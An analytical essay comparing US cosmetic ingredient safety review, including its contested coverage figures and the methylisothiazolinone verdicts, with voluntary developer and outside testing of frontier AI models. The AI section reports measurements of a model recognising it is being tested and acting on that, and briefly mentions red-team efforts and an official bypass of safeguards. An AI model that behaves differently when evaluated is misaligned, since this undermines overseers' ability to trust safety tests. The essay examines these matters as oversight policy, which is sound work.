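# What US cosmetics review suggests about the coverage of voluntary AI safety evaluations

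## How cosmetics and frontier AI models are checked for safety in the United States

In the United States, a company can put a cosmetic or an advanced AI model on the market without first showing a government body that it is safe. Much of the safety checking before sale is voluntary in both industries. For cosmetics, the best-known check is the Cosmetic Ingredient Review (CIR), a programme that the industry's trade association set up in 1976 and still funds. The Expert Panel for Cosmetic Ingredient Safety (the Panel), a board of independent scientists and physicians, reviews ingredients group by group and reaches CIR's verdicts. AI companies do most of their model testing themselves and bring in outsiders when they choose to.

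Cosmetics are a good place to study whether voluntary review that reaches only part of a market protects anyone, because the arrangement has existed there for fifty years and people have argued about it for most of that time. Much of the argument has been about coverage, meaning the share of a defined set of things that somebody has reviewed for safety, and about which set to use as the denominator. Critics long said that the Panel had covered only 11% of ingredients, a figure from an advocacy group's 2004 count, while later counts with other denominators run as high as 91%. It is hard to apply such a percentage to AI without knowing who does the checking in each industry and what they can do about a bad result.

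### What the 1938 law left to the maker

Before 1938, states regulated cosmetics under their food and drug laws, and the federal government did not regulate them. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that year after several incidents in which cosmetics had allegedly caused serious health problems, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *FDA Regulation of Cosmetics and Personal Care Products* (2022). The industry was also worried about states writing their own rules. The Act banned the sale across state lines of "adulterated" and "misbranded" cosmetics. Roughly, an adulterated cosmetic contains something that may injure people who use it in the ordinary way, or comes from an unsanitary facility. A misbranded cosmetic has a false or incomplete label.

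The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the act, but Congress never added a requirement for premarket approval of cosmetics, under which a government body must judge a product safe before a company may sell it. As FDA's *Cosmetics Q&A* puts it, "FDA-regulated does not mean FDA-approved." Drugs must either be approved or follow a standard recipe set by the FDA. Similar products can fall into different categories. For example, a deodorant is a cosmetic, but an antiperspirant is a drug. Colour additives are the exception among cosmetic ingredients, since the FDA has had to approve them before use since 1960, although coal-tar hair dyes are exempt.

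Manufacturers were responsible for everything else. As the FDA described its powers before 2022, companies had a legal duty to make sure their products were safe, but no law or regulation required specific tests, and companies did not have to share their safety data with the agency. They could rely on existing toxicology data for their ingredients and for similar formulas, and run additional tests where that seemed appropriate.

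A regulation required a warning label on any cosmetic whose safety the maker had not adequately shown. Elmer Staats, the Comptroller General and head of Congress's audit office, explained in *Lack of Authority Hampers Attempts To Increase Cosmetic Safety* (1978) that the rule had little force because the FDA could not make a company test its products or hand over the results. The agency therefore had no dependable way to tell which products needed the warning.

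The agency had more powers once a cosmetic was on sale. It could inspect the factory, and it could work with the Justice Department to seek court orders stopping shipments or seizing stock, or to bring criminal charges. It could also prohibit an ingredient by regulation, as it did with methylene chloride because of the cancer risk. It could request a recall but not order one. In practice, the government bore the burden of proof. The FDA's commissioner complained to a House subcommittee, in testimony that Staats reproduced, that cosmetics were the only products for which the agency had to prove a hazard and the industry did not have to prove safety.

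The FDA also made little use of the powers it had. Between 1974 and 1976, its inspectors and laboratory staff found over 400 violations that they thought warranted a regulatory response. The agency took 141 actions, 54 of them over a single product, and prosecuted no one.

The FDA could not require cosmetics companies to register their plants, list their ingredients or report injuries, so in 1972 and 1973 it invited them to do so voluntarily. By December 1977, Staats found, about 40% of manufacturers and packers had registered. Fewer than 20% of companies had filed ingredient lists, and fewer than 4% had filed injury reports. Fewer companies volunteered the more awkward information, and other voluntary schemes may have the same problem.

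Decades later, little had changed. PBS's *Why your cosmetics don't have to be tested for safety* reported that about a third of companies were in the FDA's voluntary database. It also quoted an agency official, Susan Mayne, telling House lawmakers that the FDA did not know whether cosmetic ingredients had gone through "adequate, if any, safety testing". Manufacturers may have done more testing than the FDA knew about. Companies did not have to list their products or report serious injuries until the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 (MoCRA). The FDA's *Cosmetics & U.S. Law* calls MoCRA the most significant expansion of the agency's authority over cosmetics since 1938, but the act did not introduce premarket approval.

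### The bills that failed and the panel that followed

Congress had several chances to go further. In January 1953, Representative Delaney introduced *A Bill To amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1953), which targeted cosmetic chemicals that qualified experts did not generally recognise as adequately tested. Miller's *Pretesting of Cosmetics for Consumer Protection* (1964) discussed another proposal, which included a provision for safety tests before marketing.

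In the 1970s Congress again considered making companies test cosmetics before sale, much as drug companies must, but did not enact the requirement. The U.S. Senate's *Cosmetic Safety Act of 1974* (1974) records a health subcommittee's hearings of 20 and 21 February 1974 on two bills, and its *Cosmetic Safety Amendments, 1975* (1975) records the subcommittee's hearing of 12 June 1975 on a further bill.

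Staats dated CIR's creation to September 1975, three months after the second Senate hearing. The trade association, now called the Personal Care Products Council, gives 1976, as does *Safety of ingredients used in cosmetics* (2005), a journal article on the programme. The difference may just be the time between a decision and a working panel. The timing is consistent with the industry setting up its own review to head off a law, but it doesn't establish that motive. The Council's *Expert Panel for Cosmetic Ingredient Safety* states instead that the FDA and the Consumer Federation of America suggested the programme and supported it. Both accounts could be true.

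Whatever the motive, nobody gave the new body any power over sales. The association's members were under no obligation to follow the Panel's findings, and fewer than 225 of the 2,200 known manufacturers were members in the first place, though these included many of the large ones. The Panel drew up its first priority list, of 189 ingredients, in October 1977 and by the following April had not finished with any of them. Three of the five people on the committee that appointed the experts held posts in the association. (That balance later shifted: by 2017 the industry had three seats out of seven.)

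The FDA told Staats's office that CIR would not "alter the need for new statutory authority". Two legal scholars whom Staats cited, J. A. Page and K. A. Blackburn, saw some use in companies pooling their safety data through CIR but thought its regulatory impact would and should be minimal. They were writing before the Panel had produced anything, so their doubts are best read as a prediction.

### How a frontier model gets tested

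A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The title changes hands every few months. In November 2026 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, presented Claude Mythos 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, as the world's most powerful model. The double name in that title reflects a practice that Anthropic described when it released the previous version, 5.1, in September. Fable is for general use and carries extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users only. (Whether that makes one model or two starts to matter as soon as anyone tries to count.)

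Before release, an AI company runs developer evaluations, which are safety tests of its own model. For example, Anthropic examined how often Mythos 5.2 recognises that it is being tested and acts on that. An investigator used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to review transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

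The figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which argues that Anthropic published little about the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. This criticism is fair, and it applies to developer evaluations in general. Outsiders know about the 43% because the company chose to look for it and publish it, and they mostly cannot measure further than the company did.

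Developers report results like these in a system card, also called a model card, which describes a model and the tests run on it. These documents have grown long. The September card is more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of it. The card for version 5.2, according to Mowshowitz, has chapters on biological threats, cyber capabilities and how well the model resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. It also covers the evaluations that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for. This policy is the company's own set of rules on when a dangerous capability requires stronger precautions.

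An outside evaluation is a safety test by a government body or an independent organisation. The 5.2 card also includes one, a report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The US government tests models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and works by agreement with developers. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department and is formally independent, though PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Britain's government testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

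Outside testing of frontier AI models depends on the developer's agreement. Before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the US government, the British AI testing institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By September, Anthropic had reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The federal framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published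 it.

### Three layers of checking

A developer needs no federal approval to release a model, but the government has shown that it can take one off the market. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

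According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it argued that the flaws found with this method were minor, already known, and discoverable with other public models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the restrictions ended about three weeks later and that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

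This is a real power to block models quickly, but it comes from export law and was used on models that customers were already using. In that respect, it looks more like the FDA seizing a batch of face cream than approving a drug.

| Layer of checking | Cosmetics | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own tests | The maker must ensure safety; before 2022 it chose the tests and could keep the results from the FDA | Developer evaluations, which the company reports in a system card |
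| A body outside the maker | CIR's Panel, which reviews ingredients and cannot stop a sale | METR, CAISSI and the British AISI, which test models when the developer agrees |
| A government power to block sale | Before sale, for colour additives only; after sale, seizure and court orders | No approval before release; after release, an export-control order in June 2026 |

CIR belongs in the middle row because its Panel, rather than the company that sells a shampoo, writes the verdict on the preservative in it. AI companies' own evaluations differ in this respect, since Anthropic writes all or most of the verdict on Claude. People who compare the two industries tend to group CIR with these evaluations because both are voluntary and paid for by industry, and both seem to fit the description "the industry reviews itself."

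In AI, METR and the government institutes are most similar to CIR, but the match is loose because the Panel judges ingredients on data that others have produced, while METR works with the model itself. A developer's evaluation is most similar to the safety tests a cosmetics manufacturer keeps on file, which for most of the past century the manufacturer did not have to show anyone.

The share of ingredients that the Panel has reviewed belongs to the middle row, and the share of AI models with published developer evaluations belongs to the top row, so the two are not directly comparable. A company may have extensively tested an ingredient that the Panel has never reviewed, and a developer may have published a 200-page system card for a model that no outsider has tested.

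## Counts of reviewed ingredients, from 11% to 91%

The 11% figure comes from the Environmental Working Group (EWG), a research and advocacy organisation in Washington. On 7 June 2004 EWG published *Skin Deep*, a report with an online database of products and their ingredients. According to EPHA's *Skin Deep* (2004), a news item from a European public health group, EWG found 10,500 chemical ingredients in personal care products, of which the Panel had assessed 11%.

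The count of reviews was sound. Eleven percent of 10,500 is about 1,155 ingredients, and *Safety of ingredients used in cosmetics*, which three members of the Panel wrote with CIR's director, gives a count of 1,194 by September 2004. CIR counts an ingredient as reviewed once the Panel reaches any conclusion about it, even that the data are insufficient to judge its safety.

Some press reports changed the meaning of the 11% figure. Grist's *Shampoos and Other Personal Products May Pose Health Risks* said that only 11% of ingredients "have been tested for safety", but EWG had counted the Panel's reviews and knew little about companies' unpublished tests. In ABC News' *How Safe Are Health and Beauty Products?* (2005), the trade association responded that companies had substantiated the safety of every cosmetic on the market, as the law required, which would put coverage at 100%. Lauren Sucher,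 EWG's spokeswoman, replied by inviting companies to publish their tests.

The denominator, 10,500, is less reliable than the numerator. *Comments for Public Meeting on "International Cooperation on Cosmetics Regulations (ICCR) Preparations"* (Houlihan, 2008) quoted the FDA's statement from 2000 that the industry was using about 10,500 cosmetic ingredients and a similar number of fragrance ingredients. (If EWG had included the fragrance ingredients in the denominator, its figure would have been under 6%.) The 10,500 was an estimate, and it was close to the number of chemicals in the *International Cosmetic Ingredient Dictionary and Handbook*, which then listed more than 10,000. The Panel members described those as chemicals that companies were using or had once used, or that a supplier only hoped to sell. If the FDA took its total from the dictionary, which seems likely, then EWG's 11% was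 the reviewed share of all listed ingredients, and the reviewed share of ingredients in products on sale was higher.

### The same 1,400 reviews over five totals

In 2007 the FDA raised its estimate to 12,500 ingredients. Houlihan, then EWG's vice president for research, told the agency in June 2008 that CIR had reviewed about 1,400 of them. That is again 11%, because the number of reviews and the estimated total had each grown by a little under a fifth.

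Houlihan also collected the other totals in circulation to show that neither the FDA nor the industry knew how many ingredients were in use. Dividing the same 1,400 reviews by each total gives very different percentages.

| Where the total came from | Ingredients | 1,400 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| An industry official, 2004 | "probably around 2,000" | about 70% |
| An industry official, 2005 | "really less than 4,000" | about 35% |
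| The FDA's records, 2008 | 4,066 | 34% |
| EWG's product database plus the FDA's records, 2008 | 8,821 | 16% |
| The FDA's estimate, 2007 | 12,500 | 11% |

The FDA thus had records of 4,066 ingredients but estimated that there were three times as many. EWG's count of 8,821 is probably the best estimate for the market that year, because EWG had compiled the ingredient lists of 29,037 products and found 4,755 ingredients that the FDA had no record of. EWG's headline figure would have been 16% if it had used that total, which is higher but still low.

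Houlihan also projected that CIR would need another 250 years to finish at its existing pace. CIR had reviewed 1,400 ingredients in 32 years, or about 44 a year, and had 11,100 left, but it did not continue at that pace.

### How the count rose

From 2010 the Panel completed reviews of more than 400 ingredients a year, up from fewer than about 100. *The Cosmetic Ingredient Review Program* (Boyer, Bergfeld and colleagues, 2017) attributes most of this increase to reviewing ingredients in groups and to read-across, which means judging an untested substance by data on similar tested ones. In one case, the Panel reopened a 15-year-old review of three related ingredients, the trimoniums, and added 64 more. In a coverage count, those 64 count the same as 64 ingredients investigated separately. Houlihan had warned that if CIR sped up, its reviews might become too cursory to be of much use, and a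 count of ingredients can't show whether that happened.

By December 2012, CIR had reviewed 3,156 ingredients, 482 of them that year. Its director, Alan Andersen, told the Panel's meeting that it had now reviewed nearly half of all ingredients in use, according to HBW Insight's *CIR Expert Panel Nears Ingredient Review Milestone*. Part of the rise from 11% a few years earlier was real, but the denominator had also changed from all the ingredients the FDA thought existed to only those in use. With the old denominator of 12,500, coverage would have been 25%.

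Boyer and colleagues gave a count of 4,740 for March 2017, along with enough detail to divide it in three ways.

- The dictionary had grown to over 21,000 entries, and 4,740 is about 23% of that. The number of reviews had quadrupled since 2004, but the dictionary had doubled, so coverage of the dictionary only doubled.
- About a third of those entries may fall outside CIR's remit because another body assesses them. Fragrance ingredients, for example, generally go to the Research Institute for Fragrance Materials. That leaves roughly 14,000 entries, of which 4,740 is about 34%.
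- Companies had reported using around 6,000 ingredients to the FDA's voluntary registry, and 4,740 is 79% of 6,000.

The 79% is an upper bound, because its numerator and denominator come from different lists. The 4,740 includes every ingredient the Panel had ever reviewed, whether or not anybody still used it. An ingredient that the Panel reviewed in the 1980s and companies later dropped is in the numerator but not in the denominator. The same is true of chemical relatives that the Panel included in a group review although no company had reported using them. CIR has a category called "No Reported Use" for ingredients with insufficient data and no known users. The true figure would count only the reviewed ingredients that are also among the 6,000, and there can't be more than 4,740 of those.

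The figure of 6,000 ingredients in use is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same article, Boyer and colleagues estimated that about 32% of the dictionary was in use, or roughly 6,700 ingredients, which lowers the ceiling to 71%. The real number was probably higher still, because reporting was voluntary.

The highest count comes from September 2021, when HBW Insight's *What Now?* reported that CIR had evaluated "up to 91%" of the ingredients used nationwide. Its executive director, Bart Heldreth, thought there was plenty left to do because the industry kept innovating and old reviews needed revisiting. Presumably CIR matched its list of reviewed ingredients against a list of those in use, instead of again dividing all reviews by all ingredients in use. If the Panel had kept up 400 reviews a year after March 2017, it would have passed 6,500 by then, and dividing that by the 6,000 ingredients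 on the old registry would have given more than 100%. The words "up to" suggest that CIR also regarded 91% as a maximum. The Personal Care Products Council, which funds CIR and has a strong incentive to quote a high number, claims only that the Panel has evaluated data for "a majority" of ingredients used in cosmetics.

CIR does not appear to have published a newer figure, although it now has much better data. Citeline's *New Era For CIR* described the programme working through the product listings that MoCRA made compulsory, and noted that the voluntary reports could give an incomplete and potentially inaccurate picture of the market. A new count is feasible, since the FDA has already used the listings to count PFAS, a family of synthetic fluorine compounds. It found 51 of these chemicals in 1,744 formulations, or 0.41% of listed products as of August 2024, according to Covington's *FDA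 Issues Report on PFAS Use in Cosmetics* (2025), and then reviewed the 25 that companies used most. Checking the Panel's list of reviewed ingredients against the same listings would replace the 91% with a figure that doesn't depend on which companies chose to report.

### Counting ingredients by how much they are used

All of these percentages measure simple coverage, in which every ingredient counts once. If $D$ is the set of ingredients in the denominator and $R$ is the set that the Panel has reviewed, simple coverage is

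$$C = \frac{|R \cap D|}{|D|}$$

The numerator is the overlap between the two sets, which is what the 79% calculation lacked.

Simple coverage treats rare and common ingredients alike. In EWG's 2007 database, glycerin was in 7,970 products and powdered or ground amethyst, listed just as "amethyst", was in one. Use-weighted coverage counts each ingredient in proportion to its use:

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_{i \in R \cap D} u_i}{\sum_{i \in D} u_i}$$

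Here $u_i$ is the use of ingredient $i$, most simply the number of products that contain it. The two measures can be very far apart. Suppose a market has nine ingredients and the Panel has reviewed only one, which is in 80 products, while each of the other eight is in a single product. Simple coverage is 1 out of 9, or 11%. Use-weighted coverage is 80 out of 88, or 91%. (That is a made-up market. The real 91% appears to be simple coverage of ingredients in use.)

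The Panel's use-weighted coverage is probably higher than its simple coverage, because CIR considers how many products contain an ingredient when choosing what to review next. Boyer and colleagues called this number a rough estimate of consumers' overall exposure. It is rough because a body lotion and a mascara each count as one product.

Weighting by use also has a drawback, because a rare ingredient can matter a great deal to the people who use it. Each hair dye is in few products, so a programme designed only to raise use-weighted coverage might never review one. CIR therefore puts one hair dye ingredient on its priority list every year. Of the nine ingredients the Panel had found unsafe by 2004, four were hair dyes.

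### From ingredients to products

People buy products rather than single ingredients, so another relevant figure is the share of products whose ingredients have all been reviewed. The Campaign for Safe Cosmetics' *Cosmetic Industry on Notice* cited EWG's 2004 analysis of nearly 7,500 products to claim that more than 99% had not had a full public assessment. In a letter to the FDA's commissioner, EWG (2007) reported that 22,697 of 23,206 products (98%) contained at least one ingredient that no publicly accountable US institution, including the FDA and the Panel, had assessed.

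EWG attached a list of 5,702 names of unassessed ingredients. Two of the most common are "fragrance", in 10,340 products, and glycerin, in 7,970.

Fragrance alone is enough to put about 45% of the database in the 98%. CIR generally leaves fragrance ingredients to another industry body, which EWG did not count as publicly accountable.

The list also contains many near-duplicates. Witch hazel has eight entries, including its bark extract, leaf extract and distillate. A toxicologist might defend some of those splits, since the chemistry of a plant extract varies with the part of the plant. Other entries are misspellings, such as "glyverin". The list includes "glycery stearate" but not glyceryl stearate, which suggests that EWG counted the correct spelling as a reviewed ingredient and the misspelling as an unreviewed one. Errors like these affect one or two products each, so they inflate the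 5,702 much more than the 98%.

Samuel Epstein, who chaired the Cancer Prevention Coalition, criticized an earlier version even though he thought the FDA was "asleep at the wheel". He told ABC News that EWG's database was "pseudoscientific". It listed purified water and table salt as untested, which he called an overstatement. The Panel had indeed never reviewed water. It declined to make water a priority, although water always scores high when CIR ranks ingredients by use. Plain water does not appear in the 2007 list.

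Even with a cleaner list, most products could contain a gap while the Panel had reviewed most ingredients. A product is fully covered only if every one of its ingredients is. If each ingredient has a probability $p$ of being a reviewed one, independently of the others, then a product with $n$ ingredients is fully covered with probability

$$P = p^n$$

With $p = 0.91$ and $n = 20$, $p^n$ is about 0.15. So at 91% coverage of ingredients, only about 15% of products would have all their ingredients reviewed.

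Twenty ingredients per product is a reasonable middle value. EWG's *Exposures add up* (2004), a survey of more than 2,300 people, found that the average adult used nine products a day containing 126 different ingredients. That makes 14 per product, which is an underestimate because products share ingredients. A much larger set of US products from 2025 averages about 26. The share of fully covered products would be 27% with 14 ingredients and 9% with 26.

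The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate $p$ from the share of products with no unassessed ingredient. In 2007, that share was about 2%, or 509 of EWG's 23,206 products. If each ingredient had had an 11% chance of being reviewed, almost no product with 20 ingredients would have qualified. For 2% to qualify, $p$ would have to be about 83%. That estimate is too high if many of the 509 were simple products with two or three ingredients. Still, it suggests that the Panel had reviewed many of the ingredients that appeared often, even when its simple coverage was low.

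Real products differ from the formula because their ingredients are not chosen independently. In a set of 100 products with 20 ingredients each, ingredient coverage of 91% would leave 180 of the 2,000 label entries unreviewed. If manufacturers spread those entries evenly, every product would have one or two and none would be fully covered. If all 180 were in nine botanical creams, the other 91 products would be fully covered. The same ingredient coverage is therefore compatible with full coverage of anywhere from 0% to 91% of products.

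Unreviewed ingredients probably cluster in the same products, since a company that sells a cream with one rare plant extract may well add several more. The relevant $p$ is also weighted by how often each ingredient is used. If that were 98% instead of 91%, about 67% of products with 20 ingredients would be fully covered. Both effects suggest that 15% is too low. But if fragrance is counted as unreviewed, as EWG did, at most about 55% of products can be fully covered, however many other ingredients the Panel reviews.

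### The retailers' count

A more recent study measured something close to use-weighted coverage, but not of the Panel's reviews. ChemFORWARD, a nonprofit that maintains a shared database of chemical hazard assessments, runs a collaborative whose members include the retailers Sephora and Ulta Beauty and the chemical company Dow. The collaborative's first report covered 8,500 products, according to ChemFORWARD. The 2025 report, which ChemFORWARD's *Beauty & Personal Care* dates to October, covered 48,000.

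Personal Care Insights' *Beauty industry giants collide for cosmetic safety* described the result as 76% of 1.25 million ingredients "verified for safety", which isn't quite right on either count. The 1.25 million must be label entries, about 26 per product, with glycerin counted again each time it appears, because there are far fewer cosmetic ingredients than that. The 76% are entries that ChemFORWARD could characterise, meaning that toxicologists had assessed the chemical and given it a hazard grade from A to F. Entries with the bad grades, D and F, made up 3.7% of the total, which leaves about 72% with a grade of C or better. The other 24% of entries had a question mark.

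The 76% and the 91% therefore do not contradict each other. ChemFORWARD grades a chemical's hazards, including those to the environment, and relies on outside firms such as ToxServices and NSF International for the assessments. The Panel judges whether an ingredient is safe for people at the concentrations companies use. An ingredient could easily pass one review without having had the other. The products in the study also seem to come largely from companies that care about "clean beauty", so they may not resemble the whole market.

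A use-weighted figure is sensitive to a few common ingredients. The share of chemicals of concern had risen from 3% in 2023, and the report attributed the rise to three frequently used ingredients that had previously been counted as unknown. Assessors had only just graded them, and the grades were worse than hoped.

### What each count can support

The counts answer different questions, and most of the quarrel over them comes from using one to answer another's.

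| Count | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 11% of 10,500 ingredients (2004) | The Panel had reached few of the ingredients that the FDA thought existed | How many of the others anyone was using |
| 34% of dictionary entries within CIR's remit (2017) | How far the Panel had got through its own possible workload | Whether other bodies had properly reviewed the rest |
| At most 79% (2017) and up to 91% (2021) of ingredients in use | The Panel had probably reviewed most ingredients that companies reported | Ingredients that companies did not report, and how common the gaps were |
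| 98% of products with an unassessed ingredient (2007) | Hardly any product was free of gaps | Whether the gap was glycerin or something worse |
| 76% of label entries (2025) | How often an ingredient on these labels had a hazard grade | Whether the Panel had reviewed it, and whether it was safe as used |

All of these counts also depend on what a review was for. In 2007 EWG asked more than 3,300 parents which products their children used. Houlihan reported that the children were exposed to an average of 61 ingredients a day, including 27 that neither the government nor the Panel had found safe for children specifically. Some of the 27 may well have had a general review.

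The counts also don't cover mixtures. EWG objected that the Panel assesses each ingredient as if people were exposed to one chemical at a time and only through cosmetics. Even if the Panel had reviewed every ingredient, an adult who applied 126 of them in a day would be exposed to a combination it had never assessed.

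## The Panel's records: how an ingredient is reviewed and what the verdicts show

The example of methylisothiazolinone (MI) shows what each review in the coverage counts involves. MI is a preservative that stops microbes from growing in water-based products such as shampoo, lotion and wet wipes. The Panel has assessed its safety several times since 2010, and the European Union's scientific committee has reached a stricter conclusion.

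### How an ingredient gets a verdict

CIR draws up its list of ingredients to review a year ahead, mainly choosing ones that are in many products or that have raised a concern. Anyone may nominate an ingredient. The FDA asked for a review of triclosan, for example, and a Panel member asked for one of the preservative quaternium-15. The Panel discusses the draft list at two open meetings, and CIR then calls for data.

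CIR neither runs nor pays for laboratory tests, so it reviews ingredients by judging existing evidence. Boyer and colleagues described the steps in the *International Journal of Toxicology* in 2017. A staff writer summarises the published studies, and CIR posts the summary for 60 days so that other people can add to it. Companies can send in unpublished studies, but *Safety of ingredients used in cosmetics* explains that these become public once a CIR assessment summarises them.

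The Panel has nine voting members and meets four times a year for a day and a half. It splits into two teams, each led by a dermatologist and including at least one toxicologist and a chemist. Each team reviews every ingredient on the agenda on its own. The next day the teams settle their differences and vote for one of four verdicts.

- Safe as used: the risk is negligible even with long-term daily use at the highest concentration that companies report.
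- Safe with qualifications, such as a cap on the concentration or a condition that the finished product must not irritate the skin.
- Unsafe.
- Insufficient data: the Panel lists the studies it would need. If companies are still using the ingredient two years later and the data have not arrived, CIR moves it to a category called "Use Not Supported".

The Panel then issues a tentative report, takes comments for another 60 days and publishes a final version, which CIR sends to the FDA's commissioner. The Panel reconsiders every ingredient after 15 years, or sooner if new evidence of harm appears. A verdict of "safe as used" covers the uses that companies reported at the time, and the concentration figures come from surveys by the trade association.

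MI can cause contact allergy. Repeated contact sensitises some people, and a much smaller amount can then give them a rash. In *Final report of the safety assessment of methylisothiazolinone* (2010), the Panel accepted that MI was a sensitiser but concluded that there was a threshold. It did not expect products with 100 parts per million (ppm), or 0.01%, or less to make anyone allergic.

The Panel would normally have reviewed MI again in about 2025. But cases of MI allergy rose quickly around the world from 2010, and the American Contact Dermatitis Society named MI its "Contact Allergen of the Year". The Panel voted to reopen the review in March 2013, according to *CIR Panel To Re-Review Cosmetic Preservative In Light Of New Allergy Data* (2013) in The Rose Sheet, a cosmetics trade newsletter. The provision for early review worked here, bringing MI back to the Panel after three years instead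 of fifteen.

### Judging ingredients by their relatives

MI got a report of its own, but many ingredients share one. At its September 2017 meeting, the Panel completed seven assessments covering 163 ingredients, 66 of them polyurethanes in a single group, according to Happi's *Final Assessments Revealed by CIR Panel* (2017). On another occasion, the Panel judged 131 ingredients together (Fiume, Heldreth and colleagues, *Safety Assessment of Alkyl PEG/PPG Ethers as Used in Cosmetics*). Grouping is the main reason output could rise so fast after 2010 with a staff of 11 and a Panel that meets six days a year. CIR also began pairing each writer with its staff chemist and toxicologist.

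CIR groups chemicals with similar structures and physical properties, and the Panel uses read-across to fill gaps in the data within a group. If one chemical has a good study of skin irritation, for example, and a similar one has none, the Panel may apply the result to both. Fiume, Heldreth and colleagues (2013) reported a typical case, in which the Panel assessed triethanolamine along with 31 related ingredients. Some of the 31 lacked data, so the Panel relied on studies of triethanolamine and on its earlier reviews of the other components of those ingredients.

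This saves a lot of time and avoids new animal tests, and investigating a sixty-sixth polyurethane separately would probably teach the Panel little. But it assumes that chemicals with similar structures do similar harm, and sometimes they don't. MI differs by one chlorine atom from methylchloroisothiazolinone (MCI), and manufacturers have long used the two together in a 3:1 mixture. In tests on volunteers, the lowest dose that made anyone allergic was 12.5 ppm for the mixture and 400 ppm for MI alone (Pedersen, Schwensen and colleagues, 2026, *Methylchloroisothiazolinone and Methylisothiazolinone 10 Years After Regulation*). This shows how much one atom can matter, although read-across did not fail here, because the Panel has assessed MI and the mixture separately.

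An ingredient's safety can also depend on the size of its molecules. After people in Japan developed allergies to soaps containing hydrolysed wheat protein, the Panel in 2014 restricted the ingredient to fragments with an average weight of 3,500 daltons or less, which the data indicated were too small to set off a reaction. Plant extracts are even harder to review because their composition varies with the species, the season and the method of extraction. The Panel often groups them by plant instead, and many of its insufficient-data verdicts are for botanicals.

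Grouping also means the Panel's errors are not independent. If it is wrong about what the polyurethanes have in common, its verdicts on all 66 may be wrong. The thousands of verdicts in the coverage counts therefore rest on far fewer separate judgements.

### Why so few ingredients fail

By March 2017 the Panel had found 4,611 of 4,740 ingredients safe or safe with qualifications, which is 97%. It had found 12 unsafe and lacked the data to decide on 117. The Panel's chair, Bergfeld (2016), in *Testimony of Wilma Bergfeld, M.D*, gave the Senate similar figures of about 95% safe and 0.4% unsafe, out of more than 4,000. (That makes at least 16 unsafe ingredients, so she may have included some that the Panel considers unsafe only in certain products.)

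The pass rate could be this high because most cosmetic ingredients are safe. Companies have little reason to use poisonous ingredients, and Bergfeld noted that some ingredients passed only after somebody supplied more data. The Panel could also be lenient. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, since a strict panel reviewing harmless substances and a lax panel reviewing a mixture of harmless and harmful ones would both pass nearly everything.

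The share of reviewed ingredients found unsafe has fallen since 2004. By then, the Panel had reviewed 1,194 ingredients and found nine unsafe. It then reviewed about 3,500 more, and the number of unsafe ingredients rose by only three. At the earlier rate, it would have risen by about 27. A lax panel might produce that pattern, but so would a sensible one that reviewed the most worrying ingredients first and later added chemical relatives of ingredients it had already passed. It would help to know the failure rates separately for ingredients that CIR picked because of a concern and for those it picked because they were common.

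The 97% also combines very different verdicts. An ingredient that is "safe when formulated to be nonirritating" counts as safe, although someone still has to show that the product is nonirritating. MI was presumably also among the 4,611.

### The disagreement with Europe over MI

Comparing the Panel with another body that reviewed the same ingredient gives better evidence on leniency. When manufacturers began using MI without MCI, around 2000, the EU allowed up to 100 ppm, the same limit that the Panel endorsed in 2010. The EU and the Panel diverged once the allergy cases came in.

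The Panel paused its review of the preservative methylisothiazolinone (MI) until it had new data on sensitisation, according to The Rose Sheet's *Viability Of Preservative MI Use Remains Unclear; CIR Tables Review*. At a June meeting, the Panel recommended limits of 4 ppm for products that stay on the skin and 100 ppm for those that people rinse off. It drew on figures from Cosmetics Europe, the European trade association, according to The Rose Sheet's *Attn. Europe*. *Amended Safety Assessment of Methylisothiazolinone as Used in Cosmetics* (2019) kept the 100 ppm limit but set no numerical limit for leave-on products. It called MI safe in them when companies formulate them to be "nonsensitizing", which a company may determine with a quantitative risk assessment, a calculation that compares people's likely exposure with a dose that should not make them allergic. The Panel later reviewed MI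 again and kept essentially the same verdict in *Amended Safety Assessment of Methylisothiazolinone as Used in Cosmetics* (2021).

The change from a number to a condition makes compliance harder for an outside laboratory to check. The laboratory can test a lotion against a limit of 4 ppm, but it would have to redo the company's calculation to check whether the lotion is "nonsensitizing".

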